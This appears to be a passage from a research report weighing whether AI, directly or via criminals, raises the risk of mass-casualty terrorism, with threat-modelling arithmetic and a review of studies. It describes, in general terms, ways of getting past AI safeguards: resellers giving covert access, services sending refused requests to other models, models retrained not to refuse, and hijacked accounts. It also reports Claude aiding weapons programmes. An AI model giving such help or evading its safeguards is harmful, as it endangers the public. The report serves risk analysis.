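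It is unclear whether the missiles improved, since the test failed. Anthropic also says the people in its weapons-development cases already had access to the hardware and expertise in it. Claude filled a gap in a programme that already had people, workshops and rockets. Someone without those would have had little use for guidance software.

GNET sees the start of a pattern, because a team in Russia separately used Claude to develop a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic thinks the team were freelancers rather than a state body, though they claimed funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence. The case supports the point that AI can replace scarce engineers, but it is weak evidence about terrorists, since the team appears to have been building a weapon for Russia's war in Ukraine.

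### Whether an armed group that governs territory is terrorist

Anthropic's account of the Yemen case does not name the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. GNET attributes the case to them because the cell was in their territory, and Juelich does the same. Both are probably right, since it is hard to imagine anyone test-firing rockets there without the Houthis' knowledge, but Anthropic has not confirmed the attribution.

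If the cell was Houthi, it belonged to a group that is close to a state. The Houthis rule a large population and have an army, and GNET calls them a non-state group because most of the world does not recognise them as Yemen's government. The Media Line reports that Saudi Arabia's ambassador to the United Nations named them alongside al-Qaida when speaking about terrorists' use of technology. But Saudi Arabia has fought a war against them, so this is weak evidence that they should be counted as a terrorist group.

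A better test is how a group uses its weapons. Terrorism is aimed at an audience beyond the immediate victims, so firing a rocket at a city to terrify its people could be terrorism no matter who governs the launch site, while firing the same rocket at an enemy airfield is an act of war. By this test, the Yemen case is evidence about a weapon that might be used for either war or terrorism.

The same test excludes some of the Boko Haram evidence. Both factions have a police service and keep order in their areas, and the motorcycle assault targeted soldiers. Much of what Juelich documents is guerrilla warfare by an organisation that also commits terrorism. It still matters because better bombs and drones can kill civilians too, but not every improvement in Boko Haram's fighting is a step towards catastrophic terrorism.

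It seems reasonable to include both groups among those who might carry out such an attack, as long as nobody treats them as typical. They have territory, money, weapons and years to experiment, while a cell of four people in a European city has none of these. The question of buying help from criminals is most open for small groups like this.

### What a group might still have to buy

Neves and Klein could point out that Boko Haram and the Yemen cell both had outside support or technical members. Islamic State sent ISWAP trainers and paid for its subscriptions, and the Yemen cell had engineers. A group without technical members or a rich patron may still have to buy what it cannot build.

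Even highly trained people sometimes use a go-between to reach AI. Anthropic describes a reseller that gave more than a dozen unrelated customers covert access to Claude, one of whom used it to draft a grant application for virus research. Another service, built for life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its products, sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Its operator returned within days of being banned. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant any harm, and a grey-market reseller is not a cybercrime gang. But these capable professionals still found it useful to have someone else handle the accounts and refusals.

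These are much the same services that Islamic State provided to ISWAP. A group that Islamic State did not know or had fallen out with could look for them on the market. It could also use open-weight models, but running a good one privately takes suitable equipment and some skill, so a group with no technical members might prefer to pay for the services.

This reply is plausible about access to AI, but access does not bring the group much closer to killing hundreds of people. In both Nigeria and Yemen, the people using AI had weapons to work on and knew enough to use its answers. A group that lacks the technical skill to set up a chatbot without a criminal's help would still need someone who could turn the chatbot's advice into a working weapon, and buying a subscription would not provide that person.

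## The view that AI makes terrorism more efficient but not catastrophic

Sceptics accept that terrorists use AI and will use it more, but doubt that this changes what terrorists can do. A group that translates its magazine in an hour instead of a week saves time, as does a plotter who asks a chatbot for details already on a public website, but neither gains a new weapon. If the sceptics are right, criminals have little to pass on that would make an attack catastrophic, so it hardly matters whether terrorists get help from them or directly from a chatbot.

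### What a tool offers a terrorist

The argument uses the idea of affordance, which the psychologist James Gibson developed to describe what an environment lets a person or animal do. A tree can provide food, an escape from a predator or a lookout post, depending on who needs it. A technology's affordances are what it lets a particular user do, whatever its maker intended. For example, in the 1970s the Provisional IRA found that a Swiss pocket timer, made to remind motorists that their parking was running out, worked cheaply and reliably in bombs.

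A tool can also seem to offer something it doesn't, because it works badly or the user misunderstands it. Scholars call this a false affordance. The mistake is easy to make with chatbots, because a wrong answer about explosives can be as fluent as a right one.

Sceptics therefore judge the danger by what makes a technology attractive to terrorists, because a list of everything AI might do for them is a poor guide. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman made one list of attractive qualities and the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin made another, with 19 qualities between them. Most are mundane, such as being cheap, reliable and easy to hide. Nobody has properly tested either list against evidence, but the qualities fall into three groups, each of which can be used to assess AI. Capability is what the tool can do and what its users believe it can do. Availability is how easily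 they can get it and use it. Effect is what they achieve with it, both physically and in the minds of the people they want to frighten or recruit.

AI does best on availability. Chatbots cost little or nothing and are easy to use. Their safeguards are also inconsistent. Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 AI models and, according to DW, got usable information 32% of the time. Access is uneven, though. In 2025, only 13% of people in Chad and fewer than 20% in Mozambique used the internet, and both countries face severe terrorist violence.

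Sceptics find that AI adds to terrorists' capabilities mostly by saving them time. It speeds up research on a target, but terrorists have been able to do that research from a laptop for years. There is little evidence that anyone has used AI to get a working method of attack that nobody knew before, though many writers have imagined it. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, similarly concluded that AI had provided nothing in the public cases that the attackers would have struggled to get elsewhere.

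The effect of AI propaganda also seems small so far. AI lets extremists produce far more of it, but everyone else is producing more content too, and people have no more time to look at it. Wells cites an analysis of posts on X by British far-right groups and personalities in early 2025. Only about 2% of those posts contained AI-generated material. More propaganda could still lead to more deaths if it won recruits, but winning recruits is very different from helping someone carry out a massacre.

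### A preference for what already works

Most terrorist groups are cautious about new weapons. A newly designed bomb that fails to explode wastes money, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to it. CSIS points out that testing the design beforehand also increases the risk of discovery. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attack.

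Terrorists have been much quicker to adopt new ways of communicating. They used newspapers in the nineteenth century, television in the twentieth and social media in the twenty-first, because terrorism needs an audience. Terrorists were killing people with knives and vehicles and broadcasting the results while presidents and prime ministers warned that they would use weapons of mass destruction. On this record, AI should help terrorists more with propaganda than with killing.

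Sophisticated weapons also depend on skills that people learn by doing. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a Hudson Institute paper by Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke, gives the example of Islamic State's car bombs in Iraq and Syria. The group made the bombs steadily more lethal through trial and error, but their quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, largely because so many engineers had died. Written instructions could not fully replace the engineers. A chatbot can do more than a manual because it can respond when something goes wrong, but it can't give its user practice.

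The same caution may explain why criminals are ahead of terrorists in using AI. Wells finds most other explanations weak. Lack of skill or money is unlikely to be the main obstacle when the tools are free and easy to use, and old, hierarchical crime groups have adopted AI successfully. But criminals have fewer ideological objections to AI, and terrorists may find that their existing methods work well enough. This last explanation would weaken Neves and Klein's argument. If extremists lag because they see little need for AI, the criminals' lead does not mean that criminal tools will soon spread to them.

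Islamic State Khorasan Province has shown limited enthusiasm for AI. According to Broekaert and Clarke, the group's magazine first called AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim, then retracted the claim. Its articles suggested using chatbots for tasks such as thinking up a modest-fashion business, and did not discuss attacks. But Broekaert and Clarke found that Islamic State supporters usually experiment first and the organisation approves later, so harmless official advice is not very reassuring. On one of the group's forums, supporters were trying chatbots for help with explosives and cyberattacks. It is unclear whether any succeeded.

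### Small gains that add up

CSIS expects change to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". As companies build AI into everyday software, extremists will use it as other people do, and inexperienced attackers will become somewhat more competent. But they will still panic and make elementary mistakes, and a complex operation will still need money, experience and people who trust each other. Any gain for attackers also has to be weighed against the gains for police and intelligence agencies, which will be able to use AI to search huge volumes of messages and pick out suspicious purchases, though it will sometimes point to innocent people.

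Broekaert and Clarke are more worried. They think AI makes the worst cases more severe but the more likely ones only moderately so, and warn that small efficiencies can compound. One reason is a problem that the political scientist Jacob Shapiro identified in terrorist groups. Members have to communicate to plan an attack, but every message gives the authorities another chance to find them, and secrecy takes time away from planning. A private chatbot could reduce both the risk and the lost time. This would be only an efficiency gain, but it could let more plots survive long enough to become attacks.

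Their forecast covers the most likely uses of AI and excludes two kinds of surprise. "Grey swans" are unlikely attacks that people can foresee, such as an AI-assisted chemical attack or a large drone swarm. "Black swans" are disasters that nobody predicted. Catastrophic terrorism would probably be one or the other, so the risk of it could be serious even if AI has only a modest effect on propaganda and ordinary plots.

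### What alarm costs

Sceptics also object that preparing for imagined disasters from AI-enabled terrorism takes limited government money and attention away from other counterterrorism work. Cyberattacks by hostile states and AI-assisted organised crime may be more likely and more damaging, and so deserve more of the effort. Neves and Klein treat AI crime as a source of terrorism, but sceptics see it as a separate and perhaps larger problem that competes with terrorism for attention.

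Repeated warnings can also increase alarm, because people find a danger more plausible the more often they hear about it. Fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the British government's case for invading Iraq in 2003. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists could attack with a few keystrokes, yet as of May 2026 nobody could confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

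These examples are good reasons for caution about forecasts, but they don't settle how much to spend. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people averages 100 deaths a year, which could justify considerable effort. Sceptics would need to show that the chance is much smaller or that the money would save more lives elsewhere, and they offer no figures for either. The trade-off is also less direct for AI companies, since money that OpenAI spends on safeguards does not come out of a police budget.

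Some scholars question how officials come to imagine AI terrorism. *The inescapable future of AI-enabled security* (Martini, 2026) examines two reports that the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre and a UN crime-research institute published together in 2021. The UN bodies acknowledged that terrorist groups had not directly used AI to improve an attack, but warned readers not to take the lack of evidence as a lack of interest. When they asked 27 experts how likely terrorists were to misuse AI, about 44% answered "very likely" and the rest "somewhat likely". The reports also included fictional scenarios, such as a drone swarm that kills an activist, whose average likelihood scores ranged from 2.8 to 3.8 out of five.

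Martini argues that exercises in which experts score invented stories make speculation look like measurement, and that officials can then use an imagined future to justify exceptional security powers without a proper political debate. The criticism of the scores is fair, since they record only the opinions of a small group. But the experts were right that terrorists would take up AI. Martini studies how officials reason and does not assess how large the danger is. Officials also need to speculate in order to prepare for anything new.

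### Why ordinary weapons may be enough

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, agrees with the sceptics that people pay too much attention to weapons of mass destruction. But in *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, Brobst argues that this focus leads people to overlook AI's help with guns and bombs. While the sceptics would spend less on countering AI terrorism in general, Brobst wants AI companies to hire specialists in conventional attacks, strengthen the relevant safeguards and take such attacks as seriously as CBRN weapons.

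Brobst compares attacks of similar kinds that had very different death tolls, counting five deaths in the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing and 168 in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The San Bernardino shooting killed 14 people, while Islamic State's attacks in Paris killed 130. Brobst attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, and AI can help with all of these.

The bombings do not fit this explanation well. The Oklahoma City bombers learned from their military training, weapons manuals and a novel. Eighteen years later anyone could find far more information online, yet the Boston bombers built much smaller and cruder devices. Practical experience may explain more of the difference than access to instructions. The Paris attackers also had a large organisation behind them. We can't tell from two pairs of famous attacks how often better information turns a small attack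 into a large one.

Still, Brobst identifies a real weakness in the sceptical view. When the threshold for catastrophe is fifty deaths, making terrorism more efficient can also make catastrophes more frequent. Both of the deadlier attacks killed far more than fifty people, and neither needed an exotic weapon. If one in ten serious attempts at an attack on that scale succeeded, and AI raised that to two in ten, the number of catastrophes would double even though terrorists could do nothing they had not done before.

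How much AI helps terrorists depends largely on why their attacks fail. Brobst agrees with Byman and Subrahmanian that incompetence and poor logistics defeat many attacks. Brobst thinks better information can solve these problems, while Byman and Subrahmanian think AI cannot remove them. Both views are probably partly right, because a chatbot can correct a bad plan much more easily than it can calm someone who panics.

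### How the argument has held up

Sceptics had already argued much of this case by May 2026, two months before Juelich's study of Boko Haram. Her interviews contradict the claim that jihadists use AI slowly and mainly for propaganda. They also suggest that poor internet access is a limited obstacle, since a small unit with a connection can answer questions for a whole faction. But HSToday notes that Juelich does not claim AI made possible any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out, so the sceptics' main conclusion about what AI has done so far still holds.

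Juelich replied to this reasoning in December, arguing that small improvements can add up to new capabilities. For example, former members said that AI had played an important part in learning to use drones as weapons. The idea of affordance supports this point, because what a tool offers depends on the user. Advice that saves an expert an afternoon may let a beginner do something for the first time.

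Terrorists' history of using simple weapons is also limited reassurance, because they avoided advanced technology for its difficulty, which AI could reduce. The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026) reports that the plans of the Yemeni weapons cell that used Claude included a type of missile normally associated with the most advanced armed forces. The cell also used ordinary commercial parts, much as the sceptics would predict. But Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report* points out that the Houthis, who were probably the group involved, already had a large arsenal, so the case does not show a group moving from simple weapons to advanced ones.

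Drones are a better warning that terrorists' preference for cheap and simple tools does not prevent a serious new threat once a useful technology becomes cheap and simple. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, a terrorism scholar whom Broekaert and Clarke quote, admitted that many analysts had dismissed early concerns about drones because they pictured terrorists trying to copy large American military ones. Islamic State instead adapted small commercial drones.

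Terrorist plots involving AI will become more common whether or not AI makes attacks more dangerous. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026) counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Wells had predicted more such cases simply because people now use chatbots instead of search engines. A rising count is therefore weak evidence against the sceptics unless the attacks also become deadlier or more likely to succeed.

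The absence of an AI-enabled catastrophe is weak evidence in the sceptics' favour too. Powerful chatbots have been widely available for only about four years. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack were 2%, the chance of four years without one would be about 92%. If AI had doubled the yearly chance to 4%, it would still be about 85%. The sceptics have good evidence that AI has not yet transformed terrorism, but four years is too short to tell whether AI has doubled the risk of catastrophe, and the models available to terrorists have improved throughout that time.

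## How a claimed route from AI misuse to mass casualties is modelled and tested

Researchers cannot settle the question by counting attacks, because four years without an AI-enabled catastrophe are compatible with AI having doubled the risk. Instead, they divide a possible attack into parts, look for evidence about each part and combine the results. Many of the numbers this requires are guesses, but the method is still useful because it shows which guesses most affect the combined estimate.

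### From a story to a formula

A threat model begins by describing each step an attacker must complete before anyone dies. AI may help with only some of these steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* sets out the steps for six risks. Terrorists could be involved in at least two of them, CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, but a mass shooting planned with a chatbot would belong to neither.

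The story becomes a calculation when researchers attach quantities to it:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is the number of attacks attempted each year. The success rate is the share of those attempts that succeed, and severity is the average harm from a successful attack. If people attempted two attacks a year, one in twenty succeeded, and each successful attack killed 200 people, the expected harm would be 20 deaths a year. In most years nobody would die, because an attack would succeed only about once a decade.

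Doubling any one of the three factors doubles the expected harm, so AI could make terrorism much worse without giving anyone a deadlier weapon.

The factors can also change in opposite directions. If chatbots encourage incompetent people to try, the attempt rate rises but the average success rate falls. If attempts doubled and the success rate halved, expected harm would stay the same, though the police would have twice as many plots to deal with. This is another reason why a rising count of plots involving AI is a poor measure of the danger.

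Most available evidence covers only part of the formula. When researchers ask chatbots for dangerous help, they learn whether the chatbots answer but not whether anyone could use the answers, as Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Controlled trials in biology, where volunteers attempt tasks with and without AI, come closer to measuring the success rate, but only for some of the steps.

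### A worked example

Analysts can use the formula to compare the transfer route, in which criminals pass AI capability to violent groups, with the direct route, in which those groups get it themselves. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that 10,000 criminals use AI, and that in a given year 0.1% of them each pass a useful capability to a different violent group. Ten groups then receive it from criminals, and another 100 get the same help directly from AI systems. If nine of the ten would have got the help anyway, the criminals have added only one group to the total.

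If 1% of groups with the capability attempt a catastrophic attack during the year, and 1% of attempts succeed, the direct route produces 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. The transfer route adds 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one every 10,000 years. Crediting the criminals with all ten groups would overstate their contribution tenfold.

The result for the transfer route depends on how many of the groups that criminals supply would have got the same help anyway.

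| Of the ten groups, how many would have got the help anyway | Groups that criminals add | Attacks a year that criminals add | Compared with the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| 9 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0005 | 5% |
| 0 | 10 | 0.001 | 10% |

Arresting every seller would prevent one attack every thousand years if there were no overlap, and none if the overlap were complete, however busy the market was. In this example the direct route remains larger whatever the overlap, because it starts with ten times as many groups.

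The transfer route could account for a larger share of the risk if AI companies made direct access to their models harder. Suppose better safeguards cut the number of groups that get help directly from 100 to five, and none of the ten groups that criminals supply could have got help without them. The direct route would then produce 0.0005 attacks a year and the transfer route 0.001. The transfer route would account for two-thirds of expected attacks, although the total would have fallen by about 85%.

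At present the overlap is probably high for anything a chatbot can provide. The computer scientist Stephen Casper says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a search of Hugging Face turns up 15,000 models that users have retrained not to refuse harmful requests. Retraining one costs a few thousand dollars at most. The overlap may be much lower for things that nobody can download, such as a hijacked account on a leading model or a skilled accomplice. It makes sense to estimate the overlap separately for each thing that criminals supply, because a single figure for "AI capability" would hide this difference.

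The example also treats every group as average, which favours the direct route. If the one group the criminals add were unusually determined and able, with a 10% chance of making an attempt and a 10% chance of succeeding, it would add 0.01 attacks a year, as many as the other 100 groups together. Neves and Klein could make their best case by finding a few people in the Com who want mass death and gain something important from its hackers. They would not then need to find a large trade between criminals and extremists.

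Finally, the figures include some attacks that groups with AI help would have carried out without it. If the groups would have succeeded in 0.5% of attempts using only books and web searches, AI is responsible for only half of the successes. AI would then add 0.005 attacks a year through the direct route, and the criminals' contribution would fall to 0.00005.

### Probability in words

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply the same formula to real evidence. They ask whether more civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a war between great powers would increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as AI improves. Their method is also relevant to the claim about criminals, because one of the mechanisms they study is the movement of skills from one kind of violent group to another.

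They rate how likely each factor is to rise, using a scale from British intelligence analysis in which phrases such as "unlikely" and "realistic possibility" stand for set ranges of probability. The table gives these ratings, first for the near term and then as AI advances.

| Pathway | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and weapons spread from conflict zones | Unlikely, then still unlikely | Likely, then highly likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Moderate |
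| Attackers plan with AI | Realistic possibility, then likely | Realistic possibility, then likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Groups coordinate through AI | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Low |

Kempkey and colleagues conclude that more conflict would probably increase the expected harm, mainly through the spread of skills and through planning with AI. They rate severity lower because attackers must still obtain materials, build a weapon and use it without being caught. They add that they may have underestimated the danger from biological weapons.

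These ratings express confidence that a factor will rise but do not estimate by how much. A forecast that a success rate is "highly likely to increase" would be correct whether the rate rose from 1% to 1.1% or from 1% to 50%, although the smaller rise would barely affect expected harm and the larger would multiply it by fifty. Kempkey and colleagues warn readers about this. They also make their ratings conditional on armed groups obtaining sufficiently capable AI, and do not forecast when that will happen.

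One rating is open to question. The spread of skills is rated unlikely to increase the attempt rate, because better skills do not give anyone a motive. Yet AI planning is expected to increase it, because people who lacked training will be able to try. The same reasoning should apply to a group that acquires a skill from someone else. The Com is a further difficulty for this rating, because newcomers may pick up both the skills and the desire to hurt people from the same contacts.

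Evidence from conflict zones can make a transfer of drone skills or equipment look better established than it is. People linked to Mexican cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. The cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, but the attacks had multiplied before the reported infiltration, so it cannot have caused that growth. Ukraine also reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 operators to the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham. The group had been making its own drones since 2019, and according to the same reporting, the aid played only a modest role.

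Kempkey and colleagues say that only human skill has moved along these paths so far, and that they have not yet seen AI capabilities do so. But former Boko Haram members gave Juelich accounts of their training by Islamic State that suggest otherwise. If those accounts are right, knowledge of AI has already spread through an armed conflict, though from one terrorist organisation to another, without involving criminals.

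Kempkey and colleagues point out that the spread of AI appears in several of their pathways, so adding the pathways together could count it more than once and exaggerate the total. Adding the transfer route to the direct route without allowing for overlap would be the same mistake.

### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt at quantification comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks and estimated how much AI increases the expected damage from each. They split the attempt rate into the number of attackers and the number of attacks each one launches in a year. This helps in studying transfer, because a criminal who sells a tool to beginners increases the number of attackers, while one who automates an existing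 operation increases the number of attacks per attacker.

The method has six steps. The first is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The nine scenarios cover phishing, data theft, the resale of stolen access, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, and espionage. The attackers range from amateurs to the best-resourced states.

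They then broke each attack into steps, using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK that groups what hackers do into 14 tactics. In the models, an attack works only if every included step succeeds, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The same arithmetic applies beyond hacking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack has four planning steps with a 50% chance each and a final physical step with a 1% chance. The whole attack succeeds about six times in 10,000. If AI made all four planning steps certain to succeed, the success rate would rise sixteenfold, to one in a hundred, but the other 99 attempts would still fail. Byman and Subrahmanian could correctly point to the failures, and Brobst to the increase, in the same attack.

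In the third step, Murray and colleagues estimated a baseline, the damage that attackers would do if AI gave them no real help. They drew on records of past attacks, and an expert reviewed each model. In the fourth step, they chose two sets of test problems as indicators of what AI can do. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Neither measures skill at deceiving people, which is central to several of the scenarios.

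Fifth, they asked experts to estimate how an AI system that could solve problems of a given difficulty would change each factor. For one scenario they used a version of the Delphi method, in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the other scenarios they used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The simulated estimates of probabilities were fairly close to the human ones, but those for the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage were often lower. The simulated estimates also had less uncertainty than the human ones, which is a concern because the subject is so uncertain.

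In the last step, a computer simulation drew a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, combined the values into a figure for annual damage, and repeated this many times. The result was a spread of possible damage rather than a single number, so a reader can see how much the experts' uncertainty affects the estimate.

The best AI available at the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models. No single factor explained the increase. AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers, so people should be cautious about assuming that it mainly helps beginners. The estimated damage rose significantly further when Murray and colleagues assumed an AI that could reliably solve every test problem.

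Murray and colleagues deliberately picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so seven out of nine is less impressive than it sounds. The result also describes the AI of 2025. Casper told Harvard Gazette in October 2026 that leading models had become superhumanly good at finding flaws and at persistent attacks, so the higher estimates are probably now closer to reality. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they published so that experts who disagree can identify which number they dispute.

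A model that states its attempt and success rates has an advantage over a general warning, because other people can challenge those rates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant wrote that even "pragmatic mitigations" could not bring the harm from dangerous AI capabilities below 100 deaths. The participant may be right, but the comment includes neither rate.

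The SaferAI models measure harm in dollars, which limits their use for assessing the risk of catastrophic terrorism. Murray and colleagues recognise that attacks on infrastructure could kill people, but dollar losses don't convert into deaths at a fixed rate.

The models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they got past the safeguards or because they modified an open model. The result doesn't depend on how they got access, so the models treat a terrorist who bought it from a criminal the same as one who downloaded a model. Someone would have to add the step of obtaining access, along with an estimate of the overlap.

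Extending the method to mass killing would be harder still. Cyberattacks are common, so researchers can estimate a baseline from past records. Terrorist attacks that kill hundreds of people are very rare, and AI is not known to have been decisive in any of them.

### Events with no precedent

Suppose one kind of attack kills ten people every year and another kills a thousand people about once a century. Both average ten deaths a year. But there is about a 90% chance that ten years of records would include no attacks of the rarer kind, and someone relying on those records might conclude that the risk was zero. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency to judge future dangers only by past ones the Lucretius problem.

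One proposal divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts cannot assign a probability to a catastrophe they have not imagined. The proposal therefore has one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. The teams alternate repeatedly, and decision-makers then combine the results. Over time, more catastrophes move from the unimagined category to the imagined one.

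The mathematics comes from insurance. In its simplest form, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from a random number of events, each with a loss of random size. The average total loss is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss per event. For terrorism, the expected number of events is the attempt rate multiplied by the success rate, which gives the same formula as before. Insurers also want to know the whole range of possible losses, because a risk that averages ten deaths a year could still kill a thousand people in one day.

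Carpenter and colleagues show that under certain assumptions, including about the cost of producing scenarios, their process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. This result comes from an idealised model, not a trial with real underwriters. A partial precedent is an American terrorism-insurance programme under which insurers have had to estimate their losses from an invented attack with radioactive material on a named city. They had to estimate the cost of the attack but not its likelihood, which would have been much harder to judge and is the main point of disagreement about catastrophic terrorism.

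Scenarios can mislead because a story usually feels more believable as it gains detail, although every added detail makes it less likely to happen exactly as told. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) criticised the use of fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI on security, particularly when the stories replace thinking about probabilities. Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters is a sensible response, because the underwriters then have no stake in the scenarios they judge. It also partly answers Martini's complaint about experts who score invented stories, but the underwriters' numbers would still be opinions.

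A scenario about criminals and terrorists would be most useful if it explained the steps that people tend to skip: why the extremist went to a criminal at all, what the criminal supplied that a free model did not, and how that helped to kill people. An underwriter could then estimate the probability of each step. A scenario that began when the extremist already had a powerful "criminal AI tool" would leave out the steps in dispute.

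### Predictions made before an attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which the Belfer Center published in October 2026, assumes that such an event has happened and works backwards to its causes. Casper and the other contributors define a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They limit the study to cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

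In the interview, Casper said that the first such event will probably be a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and that the model behind it will probably be either open-weight or a proprietary model with poor safeguards. Casper expects attackers to use such a model because a company that uses every available protection can make its own model very secure, though not perfectly so, and attackers will look for something easier.

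The expectation about the kind of attack is a weak test of the competing views. Casper bases it on what AI companies and government institutes worry about, which may be the wrong things. If a gunman or bomber killed sixty people with a chatbot's help, the attack would fall outside the pre-mortem's scope and so would not refute its predictions. It would support Brobst, who argues in Breaking Defense that AI companies should give conventional attacks similar weight. A cyberattack that cost a billion dollars but hurt no one would count as a major event, but sceptics could still say that AI had not helped terrorists to kill on a large scale. They would find it much harder to explain a biological attack by people with no scientific training.

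Casper's expectation about the model is more useful, but it would come true whether a terrorist took the direct route, by downloading an open model, or the transfer route, by buying a modified copy of the same model from a criminal. To tell the two apart, investigators would have to find out how the attacker got the model and whether the attacker could have managed alone. The evidence would clearly favour Neves and Klein if the attacker had used a well-protected commercial model through a hijacked account bought from criminals. Casper's expectation would then be wrong, and the criminals' contribution would be hard to dismiss.

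Casper also says that something will eventually happen, which can't be disproved however long we wait. A more specific forecast, which people will soon be able to check, is that open models might match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, since they tend to lag about six months behind the best closed models. If that happens, it will suggest that the overlap for hacking tools is growing, because extremists will be able to download abilities they might previously have had to buy, but it won't show whether any of them want to.

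Juelich is one of the pre-mortem's authors. The pre-mortem and the Boko Haram study both draw attention to terrorists' use of AI models and to failures by the companies that make them, so counting them as two separate sources would count one researcher's judgement twice. However, Juelich's interviews are about guns, bombs and drones, while the pre-mortem is about cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

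Predictions are most useful when they are connected to decisions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that governments tie changes of plan to events they can observe, and notes that an official learns little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would alter the odds. A police chief who learns that there is a 1% yearly chance of an AI-enabled massacre, for example, still does not know whether to arrest the people selling AI tools. That depends on how much of the 1% comes from buyers who have no other source for them.

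### Five questions for a claim of convergence

Claims that criminals and terrorists are converging often combine several kinds of evidence, such as shared members, similar methods and tools sold through the same channels. Five questions help separate evidence of a route to mass killing from evidence that the two groups merely have things in common.

1. Did a capability move? An advertisement or a shared chat channel creates an opportunity for this, but better evidence would be a record of a sale, a buyer who describes what they learned, or the tool itself on an attacker's computer.

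2. In which direction did it move? Skills can pass from criminals to terrorists, from terrorists to criminals, or between groups of the same kind. The cartels' reported drone training would be a transfer from a war to criminals. Islamic State's lessons for Boko Haram went from terrorists to other terrorists. Both are evidence that violent groups learn from outsiders, but neither is an example of criminals equipping people who want to kill many.

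3. Would the recipient have had it anyway? The comparison should be with what that person could realistically have got at the time, including free models. This question will often be the hardest to answer, because investigators can find out what an attacker used more easily than what the attacker would have used instead.

4. Does it help with killing? Many of the tools on sale in extremist channels would be of little use against a crowd. Money is a more awkward case. A group could spend the proceeds of an AI-assisted fraud on weapons, so it is necessary to ask whether lack of money was what had been holding the group back.

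5. What finding would count against the claim? Someone who thinks criminals are a major source of terrorists' AI capability should expect investigators to find purchased tools or criminal helpers in a fair share of serious plots. If they examined twenty such plots and found that every attacker had used an ordinary chatbot account or a free download, the claim would be in trouble. A supporter could reply that the successful buyers had escaped notice, but would then need to say what evidence of them should eventually turn up, and by when.

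## Whether criminals' skills and tools reach people who want to kill many

Criminals supplied terrorists with guns, explosives, forged documents and money long before chatbots existed. The transfer of AI tools that Neves and Klein describe would be a new form of this trade, which is part of what researchers call the crime-terror nexus. The older cases are much better documented than anything involving AI, and a few ended in attacks that killed well over fifty people.

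### Alliances, mergers and shared recruits

In *The Crime-Terror Continuum*, Makarenko (2004) linked growing ties between criminals and terrorists to the end of the Cold War, when governments reduced their support for terrorist groups and many of the groups turned to crime for income. Makarenko placed these ties on a continuum. At one end, criminals and terrorists cooperate, sometimes for a single deal and sometimes in a lasting alliance. Towards the middle, they adopt each other's methods and may become hybrids. At the far end, a group's motives change so much that it becomes the other kind of group, as when a guerrilla army becomes a drug business.

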